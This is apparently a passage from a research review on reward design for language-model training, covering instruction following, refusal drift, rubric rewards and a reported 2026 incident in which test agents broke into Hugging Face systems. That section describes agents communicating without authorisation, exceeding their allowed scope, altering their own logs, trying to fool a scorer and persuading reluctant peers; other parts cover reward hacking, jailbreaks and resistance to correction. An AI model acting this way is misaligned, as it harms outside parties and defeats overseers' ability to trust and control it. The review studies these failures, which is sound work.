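Peng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 model without comparisons, starting from the version before preference tuning. Their reward raised its IF-Eval score from 68.4 to 84.5, above the 79.7 they measured for the finished Tülu 3, which had also learned from about 271,000 preference pairs. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while the finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9. Checks and a judge therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the starting model and the finished one. AlpacaEval scores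 models by comparing answers, which may favour a model trained on comparisons, but that alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point difference.

Preference pairs were a poor substitute for directly rewarding checkable constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checks to train one model directly with GRPO and another with DPO on pairs of passing and failing answers. The GRPO model scored 89.7 on IF-Eval and the DPO model 79.7. Guo and colleagues got no improvement from DPO on their instructions. *STAIF* (2026) accordingly uses preference training for soft constraints and verifiable rewards for hard ones.

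### Does training on reasoning make models less obedient?

The rewards discussed so far cover the constraints in an instruction but not the request itself. In mathematics, the reward usually covers only the answer, leaving out any wishes about how to present it. Tu and colleagues list weaker instruction following among the drawbacks of such training, citing two studies.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 mathematical problems. The best of 23 reasoning models met all the constraints on 50.7% of problems. This result alone doesn't show that training caused the failures, so the researchers also trained four models on about 40,000 problems with a reward for correct answers. They trained other copies of the same models to imitate correct solutions by QwQ-32B. The table shows the number of problems, out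 of 420, on which each model met every constraint, converted from the paper's percentages.

| Model | Before | Correctness reward | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 40 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 44 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 33 | 34 |

All the changes are in the same direction, but only the second model's loss under the correctness reward was large enough to rule out noise with any confidence. Imitation did at least as much damage in three of the four models, much as it did with abstention. All four models also followed few instructions to begin with, so we can't learn much from the experiment about a well-tuned assistant. In DeepSeek's R1, a long stage of training on task rewards hardly changed the IF-Eval score once the model had learned from examples to follow instructions.

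Reasoning length seems to matter more than the reward. Fu and colleagues trained a small distilled model with the same correctness reward and four limits on answer length.

| Limit in tokens | Constraints followed, out of 420 | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 28.7 |
| 2,000 | 69 | 36.3 |
| 4,000 | 71 | 40.0 |
| 8,000 | 60 | 39.8 |

They read this as a persistent trade-off between reasoning and obedience. But with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model gained four points in mathematics while its obedience fell by the equivalent of one problem. Obedience fell more with the 8,000-token limit, and mathematics did not improve further. One possible cause is that a long chain of thought puts a lot of text between the instruction and the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%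 but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%.

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the other study that Tu and colleagues cite, tested prompts, not training. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the IF-Eval scores of 13 of 14 models, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The models often planned the content but missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. R1 scored 83.3% and V3 85.2%, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two models differ in other ways.

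Rewards can correct the habit of adding extra "helpful" text. *SciIF* (2026) trained a model with a verifier for scientific instructions and tested it on IF-Eval. The model improved mostly on constraints that such text would violate, such as length limits and forbidden words.

Models follow instructions about the reasoning itself less often. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open models, including R1, to reason in a certain language, format or length, and each complied in less than a quarter of cases. Compliance was lower on harder problems. Without scores from before training, these figures don't show that rewarding the final answer caused the low compliance.

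### Conflicts that only the user can settle

Sometimes a request conflicts with its constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models prioritize the recipe, while those trained on checks tend to prioritize the constraint. Either could be right, depending on whether the user wants a usable recipe or a word game.

A sensible assistant might ask about the user's priorities, but the rewards described above score the reply as if it were the finished answer. The question contains no recipe, so IntentCheck would presumably reject it, and a minimum length requirement would too. Guessing what the user meant has some chance of earning the reward, so the policy has the same incentive to guess as it does on questions it can't answer.

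IF-Eval and IFBench don't count clarifying questions, and Pyatkin and colleagues removed prompts from IFBench where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both. A model can therefore score high on these tests even if it never asks a question, or if it overrides a choice the user has already made. To reward a good question, a developer would have to continue the conversation with a real or convincingly simulated user and score what the user finally gets.

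## Safety: harmful requests and systems outside the task

A model should refuse some requests even when their meaning is clear, such as a request for help stalking an ex-partner. Training on mathematics or code never scores replies to such requests, so it neither rewards refusing nor penalizes helping. Refusals mostly protect people other than the user. Agents, which act through software tools, can also harm outsiders during a legitimate task, and a score for the result doesn't count that harm either.

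### Refusals before and after training on mathematics

The main argument that safety suffers is that people can easily manipulate reasoning models. Tu and colleagues report that automated jailbreaks of leading reasoning models succeed almost every time in the settings studied, and that success rises with the number of attempts and the amount of text an attacker can supply. They attribute the danger to long chains of thought, which leave more room for unsafe content and for private details from the prompt. The exposure is worst when anyone can read the reasoning, as with open models.

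These findings are about finished models, and Tu and colleagues don't report refusal rates from before and after RLVR. Length can also be a side effect of other kinds of training. The Tülu 3 results come closer to a test because they include safety averages from before and after RLVR. The average fell by 1.7 points, but a change that small could be noise.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models that they or others had trained with rewards for correct mathematics or working code. They gave each model and its starting model the same 1,418 unsafe prompts, drawn from five collections covering hate speech, physical danger and other harms. One automatic judge decided whether each reply was harmful, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

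On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1) and left the harmfulness score about the same. By contrast, two models trained to imitate worked solutions had a rate of harmful replies 24.8 points higher than that of their starting model.

The average hides a good deal. The table shows the share of harmful replies on the largest collection, which has 1,000 prompts.

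| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (another algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
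| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The improvement comes from the two runs that began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by far the least safe starting model. The rate on this collection rose in the other four RLVR runs. Three of those increases are small enough to be noise. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase of 5.8 points is about four times its standard error, although it hardly changed on the four smaller collections. So RLVR did not always preserve safety, but it harmed this model far less than imitation did.

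That contrast has weaknesses too. The imitation models were trained on different data, and Cho and colleagues stopped their own RLVR runs early, so the two groups may differ in how much they learned as well as how they were trained. The prompts were also unsafe instructions rather than the repeated automated attacks that worry Tu and colleagues, so a model could keep refusing them and still have become easier to jailbreak.

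### What the theory of safety drift covers

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why refusals should survive. They suppose that each answer follows one of several patterns r, and that a pattern has a fixed probability g(r) of success at the task and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the starting probability of each pattern by a weight w(r) = e^(g(r)/β) and rescales. It follows that

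change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both quantities computed under the starting model. If safe patterns are neither more nor less successful than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same. A mathematics reward that is zero for every reply to a harmful request satisfies this automatically, because all the weights are then equal.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Models trained on ordinary mathematics problems stopped abstaining on unanswerable ones, which the training had never included, so training on one kind of prompt can affect behavior on another. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also affects refusals.

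For prompts where success and safety are related, Cho and colleagues prove a worst-case limit on how much average safety can change. The limit is the square root of the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old one, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. This limit can be very loose. Suppose every pattern either always succeeds or always fails, and the starting model succeeds half the time. With a weak KL penalty, the successful patterns double in probability and the rest vanish. The χ² divergence is then 0.5 × 2² − 1 = 1, so the limit is also 1. Since average safety only ranges from 0 to 1, a limit of 1 allows any possible change.

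### Why training on a model's own answers changes less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a more general reason for the gap between RLVR and imitation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, either with GRPO and a pass/fail reward or by imitating example answers. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They also tested older abilities, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. Reinforcement learning left these almost unchanged, while models trained by imitation reached similar scores on the new task but lost a lot of their old abilities, especially in mathematics.

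Their explanation starts with the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the answers itself, so an update can only reweight answers it already produces fairly often. Imitation trains the policy on answers from outside and pulls it towards them, even if it would rarely produce them itself.

In the earlier three-answer example, the policy began with 30% right answers showing habit A, 10% right answers showing habit B and 60% wrong ones. There are many ways to become right every time, and they lie at different distances from that starting point:

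| Always-right policy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|
| A 75%, B 25% | 0.92 |
| A 100% | 1.20 |
| B 100% | 2.30 |

The first row shows the distribution that remains after sampling from the original policy and discarding the wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution is always the closest to the original policy among those that earn the full reward, and that under certain conditions policy-gradient training converges to the closest full-reward policy it can represent. If the examples for imitation all happen to show habit B, training produces the distribution in the last row, which is equally accurate but two and a half times as far from the original policy as the first.

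The theorem idealises training as a series of completed projections onto the set of policies that are always right. Ordinary small gradient steps can end at a different policy, and in the earlier calculation they amplified the common habit, A, until it displaced habit B. But a policy that always shows A is much closer to the start than one that always shows B. So "closer" fairly describes the tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that every quality survives.

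Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea in a small image experiment. They first trained a network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as right for an even digit. How much it forgot about clothing depended almost entirely on how far its answers about digits had moved from the original ones, measured by KL divergence (R² = 0.96). The change in its parameters predicted forgetting much less well. In the language models, the link with KL divergence was weaker but still clear (R² = 0.71).

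When the researchers chose the labels for imitation to stay as close as possible to the original network, the trained network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Imitating the answers of a model already trained by reinforcement learning also worked about as well as reinforcement learning. Training toward a target close to the original network therefore protects old abilities, and reinforcement learning tends to find such a target by default.

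They also tested SimPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers like those used in preference learning. Here, the pairs combined correct answers from the imitation data with wrong ones from another model. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as imitation, while a method that sampled the policy's own answers and learned only from the correct ones caused about as little as GRPO. Adding a round of training on preference pairs from another source could therefore disturb a model's earlier habits more than a round of RLVR would.

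None of the tests in *RL's Razor* measured refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, and they can't yet explain why a large shift on one task damages others.

### The part played by the KL penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty in their experiments with language models, so sampling alone kept the trained models close to the original. If distance from the original model on the new task predicts forgetting elsewhere, adding a penalty should help protect old abilities further. They note that practitioners have seen it help.

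But the penalty applies only to prompts in the training set. If these are all mathematics problems, it compares the new and old policies' solutions but not their replies to harmful requests, so it protects refusals only indirectly, by keeping the whole model from drifting. The protection also depends on the penalty's weight and reference model. Cho and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run used a weight of only 0.001, and a reference model that changes during training, like R1-Zero's, does not hold the policy to its starting point. A developer who wants direct protection could add harmful requests to the training prompts and penalize the policy for changing its replies to them.

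### A refusal has to be there before training can preserve it

Staying close to the starting model helps safety only if the starting model was safe. In the table from Cho and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave harmful replies to 38% and 53% of the prompts after RLVR, while the chat-tuned model of the same size gave them to 15% and 17%. Most of that difference was there before RLVR, when the rates were 63% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 14% for the chat-tuned model, and much of it probably came from the chat tuning.

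The finding that RLVR preserves safety suggests only that a developer may not need preference rewards during the mathematics stage to keep a model refusing harmful requests, as long as an earlier stage taught it to refuse them. Someone still had to decide which requests the model should refuse, since answers to mathematics problems don't contain that information.

The earlier stage need not have used comparisons, though. DeepSeek trained R1's harmlessness reward on answers individually labelled safe or unsafe, and a model can also learn to refuse by imitating good refusals.

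Tu and colleagues note that, conversely, safety training can make a reasoning model worse at mathematics and programming unless developers stage and balance it carefully. A developer who watches only the task score would therefore have a reason to do less safety training. The effect also suggests that safety and task success compete to some extent, so the theory's assumption that they are unrelated may not hold everywhere.

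### When breaking a rule helps the score

For agents, that assumption often fails. Suppose an agent has to bring a company's delivery figures up to a target, and it works carefully half the time and cuts corners the other half. When it works carefully, it meets the target 40% of the time and follows the rules 90% of the time. When it cuts corners, those rates are 80% and 50%. At first, it therefore follows the rules in 70% of runs. Even if the check on the target is perfectly accurate, optimising for the target under the formula above lowers this to about 61% with β = 0.4, and to about 51% with a weaker penalty of β = 0.1.

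Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, measured how existing models behave under this kind of pressure. (This is a different Li from the first author of *When Thinking Fails*.) They built 40 scenarios in simulated workplaces, each tied to a measured business result. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions demand the result and another in which the agent only has an incentive to reach it, so a violation in the second version is more clearly the agent's own choice of means. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) covers the related problem of rule violations by persistent agents in realistic work environments.

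Across 12 models, agents broke an ethical, legal or safety constraint in 0.0% to 62.8% of runs, and most models did so in at least 25%. At least one model had a rate of zero, so pressure for a result doesn't by itself make violations inevitable. These figures don't show which kind of training accounts for the differences between models. Finding out would require comparing copies of one model trained with and without rewards for results, as in the experiments on code security.

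### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents have to attack a piece of software in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and bring back a hidden string of text called a flag as proof. The instructions allowed them to break in only through one specified weakness.

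Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

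Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken through the specified weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed in the agents' messages were among those 198.

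On such a task, a pass/fail score encourages an agent to carry on, just as it encourages a model to guess instead of saying "I don't know". But an agent with tools can do much more than write a wrong answer.

### What the agents were looking for

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. In August, OpenAI also named looking up solutions online as a main reason for the agents' behavior. METR, however, thinks agents joined the attack itself mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

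METR's evidence for this is that within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had found a general way to work out the flags. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the permitted weakness. Large groups of agents then looked for ways to make an illegitimate pass look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that effort. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they would have had little interest in a real solution.

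They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve the score.

A defender of exact rewards can fairly point out that the scorer was faulty by the definitions used for checkers, because it would have accepted a flag that the agent had obtained by breaking the rules. A scorer that always detected forbidden methods would give an agent no reward on an impossible task, whatever the agent did, so training with it would never reinforce an attack on that task.

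This defence has two limits. First, an agent that completed a solvable task by the permitted method and also broke into another company's servers would still get full marks from an exact scorer, because the damage is outside the task. Second, the agents in July acted on a mistaken belief about the score. They already believed their scorer was strict and were trying to fool it, so a more accurate one would not necessarily have stopped them.

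The incident also shows that a program that checks a log without error gives a correct result only if the log is accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had altered small parts of the log of their own actions. All the alterations it found were small tests, but it can't rule out others that were better hidden. Altering the log is close to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, although the agents' goal of passing may have come from training.

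The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope or unethical. One agent stopped over such a concern, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. METR attributes this to the agents' belief that the shared research would be useful and to a general inclination to help their peers. A few refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

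### Whether training on results was the cause

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during one run. In one example, an agent had to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface to access the original, copied it into its submission and earned a high reward. Training reinforced such probing, and OpenAI says this "may have contributed" to the later behaviour.

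This is a plausible link between rewards for results and the break-in, but the reward in that example was faulty because it accepted a copy as a recreation. The example is therefore better evidence of the harm inexact rewards do than of what an exact one would do. OpenAI traces another of the contributing habits, unauthorised communication, to training in which agents were supposed to work together, so the task score isn't the only possible cause. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication to May, two months before the attack.

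Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with different rewards. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the research model's training from its report. In late July, just before its investigation began, METR called on AI companies to investigate how the motives behind such incidents arise from training and deployment. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR says Anthropic has described similar ones, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

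The conditions were also unusual, because these were evaluations of attacking skills and OpenAI had left out protections that it uses for customers. When OpenAI tested the model after the incident with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software, its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. This change required no new training, which suggests that a model can be capable of restraint but not exercise it when nothing in its situation prompts it to. OpenAI also says that its automatic monitor of agents' reasoning, which was not running during the original evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Such monitoring relies on the long chains of thought that Tu and colleagues see as a privacy risk. People had also missed earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face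 breach* (2026).

### Whether preference learning would have prevented it

METR believes that neither of the OpenAI models in the break-in was "helpful-only", meaning trained to comply without learning to refuse. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public product. The reports don't specify how much either model was trained on people's comparisons of answers. Any such training they had did not prevent the attack, but if the research model had none, the incident provides little evidence about whether it would have helped.

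Comparisons can teach an agent restraint only if whoever makes them can see what the agent did. A person who compared two final submissions from ExploitGym would have seen two flags. To notice the break-in, they would have had to read the transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. METR's team had to hand most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

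Those readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a mistake that matters for any reward based on a model's judgement. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change.

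## Ways to reward what the task score leaves out

The lenient summaries of the Hugging Face break-in show the risk of asking a model to judge conduct that no program can score. Developers have other ways to reward unstated requirements, and some don't use preference learning, contrary to step 4 of the opposing argument. Several of the fixes described earlier did not compare answers, including DeepSeek's reward for staying in one language and the extra reward for saying "I don't know" to unanswerable problems. The main options differ in what they need from people and in how they fail.

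| Method | What people supply | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Further program checks | A requirement precise enough to code, and its weight | The policy satisfies the rule but not its purpose |
| Exact rewards for the reasons behind a decision | A formal definition of a good reason | Few tasks allow one, and the definition may omit something |
| Rubrics scored by a model | Criteria and weights, often for each prompt | The judge makes mistakes, or the rubric has gaps |
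| Feedback from a model that applies written principles | A general list of principles | Much depends on how the model interprets them |
| Reward models trained on comparisons | Many choices between answers | The policy exploits errors in the learned reward |
| Values already in the starting model | Nothing new | Task training can weaken habits that were rare or costly |

### Checking the reasons as well as the result

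Program checks have worked well for requirements that someone could define, such as small edits or the absence of common security flaws. They fail when a policy passes them without meeting their purpose. For example, one model avoided security flaws by writing empty programs. The check itself may also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites an audit in which the checks for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified accepted an incorrect patch.

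The main experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses a check without such errors to test the reasons given for a decision. A model has to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the level of authorisation. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can go through all of them and work out which features determined the decision.

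A set of features is sufficient if no change to the other features could alter the decision. The exact reward looks for the smallest such sets and combines two measures of an explanation:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P (precision) is the share of cited features that matter, and R (recall) is the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites. The reward also penalizes explanations that are too long or state the wrong decision.

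Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites exactly those three features gets a score of 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.55. A reward for sufficiency alone would give both explanations full marks.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps on the exact reward, and trained copies of the model on deliberately degraded versions of that reward. They used the exact reward to score every copy's answers, but those scores did not influence the degraded runs. Before this training, the model scored 0.731 on new sets of rules. Where the table gives two figures, they come from separate runs.

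| Reward used in training | Exact score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Right decision only | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
| Random errors, 5% per feature | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% per feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% per feature | 0.641 |
| Similar features treated as one | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
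| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall rewards measure exactly what they are meant to measure, but neither penalises irrelevant reasons. Models trained on sufficiency learned to pad their explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. This is direct evidence that optimising an exact score can damage a quality the score doesn't measure.

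Rewarding the right decision had less effect. The final score of 0.714 has a standard error of 0.024, so explanations may not have become worse. The model almost always gave the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no difference in reward to learn from.

Some inaccurate rewards did better than these exact but incomplete ones. The reward with a missing rule often gave explanations the wrong score, but it still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on that ranking. The language model judge also did no measurable harm, although the experiment tried only one judge, in one run.

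The size of the damage is uncertain. In the original runs, models trained on sufficiency ended 0.218 below those trained on the exact reward. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, and they couldn't explain the difference. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. Few tasks have a list of possible cases short enough for a program to search.

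Building the exact reward did not involve comparing explanations, but someone had to decide that irrelevant reasons make an explanation worse. The sufficiency runs show how much depended on that decision.

### Rubrics and the qualities they omit

Rubrics extend checks to requirements that a program can't test. A model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted average. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the form

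reward = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the judge considers criterion k met and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is its weight.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one in such an average. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for telling a patient to seek emergency care and 1 point for each of six background facts. An answer with all the facts but no emergency advice scores 0.6, while an answer with only the emergency advice scores 0.4. A developer can give that advice more weight or group criteria that must all be met, but either change requires a judgment about which failures matter most.

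In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the judge's mistakes separately from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with a different rubric for each prompt. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts weren't used in training.

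Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or mistook a related idea for the required one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This is the familiar pattern of over-optimisation, even though the judge applied explicit criteria.

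Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak in the panel's score without using the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of that peak. The measure can suggest when to stop training on a rubric, but it doesn't show whether the rubric contains the right criteria.

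Using a stronger training judge did not protect qualities that the rubric left out. In the medical run with that judge, panel members using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but judges from the same panel without the rubrics preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the judges without rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

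The rubrics help explain this result. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding something undesirable. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the weights caused the decline, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each configuration only once.

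The judges without rubrics are an inexact standard too. They were models, and one of the qualities they rated was conciseness, which may have lowered their ratings of long answers. But they preferred the shorter answers, so a general bias towards long answers can't explain their preference.

These judges found the problem by comparing two answers without a list of criteria, so comparisons can reveal a missing requirement before anyone has named it. A developer could train on such comparisons, or use them to find the fault and then write a criterion against it.

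Other work tries to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each training step, so the policy doesn't keep optimising the same list. This can't add a requirement missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair rubric defects before reinforcement learning begins.

### Written principles and a model's interpretation of them

Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Constitutional AI uses one fixed set of principles for every task instead of a new rubric for each prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model chooses which of two answers better follows a principle, and a reward model learns from those choices, so people write general principles instead of judging thousands of answers for harmlessness. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

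Training on a model's comparisons instead of people's reduces human labour, but it is still preference learning in the narrow sense because the training data consists of comparisons. The principles the model applies, such as "avoid harm", also leave much to interpretation. If the model fails to recognise a kind of harm, the policy gets no penalty for causing it.

Policies can also exploit subtler biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge so that they can see when a policy starts exploiting them. In ordinary training, several biases may operate at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. Clearer principles would help with ambiguous wording but wouldn't necessarily remove a judge's preference for, say, a confident tone.

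### Learning the criteria from comparisons

An ordinary reward model doesn't require annotators to explain their choices, so it is useful for qualities such as tone, which people may recognise without being able to define. Its weakness is the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. *RubricArmor* notes that researchers try to limit this with methods such as combining several reward models.

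Comparisons may determine what goes into a rubric, so treating the two as alternatives can be misleading. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, Rubric-ARM, for tasks such as creative writing. One model writes a rubric for each prompt, and another uses it to choose between two answers.

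Both models start from Qwen3-8B and first imitate synthetic examples of rubrics and judgements. They then learn from pairs of answers for which the dataset records a preference. The central reward is

R = 1 if the judge's choice matches the recorded preference, and 0 otherwise

The judge trains first while the rubric writer stays fixed, then the two switch roles. The writer earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to the recorded preference. Nobody labels the criteria as right or wrong.

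For example, suppose people prefer a short apology to a long one. A rubric that lists brevity as a criterion leads the judge to the preferred answer, while one that lists only sincerity may give it no basis for choosing. The same process would also reward a bad criterion if it predicted people's choices. If annotators tended to prefer confident answers, true or not, the rubric writer could learn to list confidence as a criterion.

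The policy's training also uses comparisons. In one version, the judge compares each new answer with a reference answer from the same policy, once in each order. The reward is the share of these two comparisons that the new answer wins (0, 0.5 or 1). In another version, Rubric-ARM labels pairs of answers for DPO.

Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% for Rubric-ARM on benchmarks for reward models. Its rubrics are in plain language, so people can inspect the criteria behind a judgement more easily than they can interpret a single learned score. But its rubric writer and judge both still depend on preference data.

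### Rewards from measured outcomes

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to comparisons for a different reason. They argue that people who judge an action before seeing its consequences can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognise, so training on their judgements limits what a system can discover. They favour "grounded" rewards, which measure effects in the world. A language tutor's reward might depend on exam results, and a health assistant's on resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

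People can provide grounded rewards too. A user who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good has experienced the result, unlike an expert who judges the recipe on paper. The objection therefore applies only to human judgments made in advance.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a single measured signal doesn't seem enough for an assistant that has to serve many goals. They suggest using a neural network to compute the reward from the system's interactions with the user and the environment. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

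The network would then adjust how it chooses and combines these signals based on the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton describe user feedback as the "top-level goal" and the measured signals as the lower level of optimisation. They expect a little feedback to support a lot of autonomous learning. Their system would therefore rely less on comparisons collected in advance, but it would still learn what users want. They also say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

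The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Even accurate measurements could be incomplete. A device could count every step correctly without detecting that the extra walking had injured the user's knee. The user could complain and change the reward, but only after noticing the injury and connecting it with the advice.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that this kind of correction would eventually fail. In its example, a user presses "good" and "bad" buttons to adjust the weights on 100 measured signals. If every combination of those signals rewards dangerous behavior by a sufficiently capable agent, the user's feedback can only select among dangerous rewards. The critique accepts that developers can correct faulty rewards by trial and error for now, but argues that a very capable agent could plan around attempts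 to correct it.

The argument about the 100 signals holds only if every combination is dangerous. Silver and Sutton's network might be more flexible, because it would also receive the user's conversations as input, and the critique includes a caveat that its interpretation may be wrong. The warning about resisting correction doesn't depend on that detail, but it concerns future agents much more capable than the models in the experiments above.

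### Values the model already has

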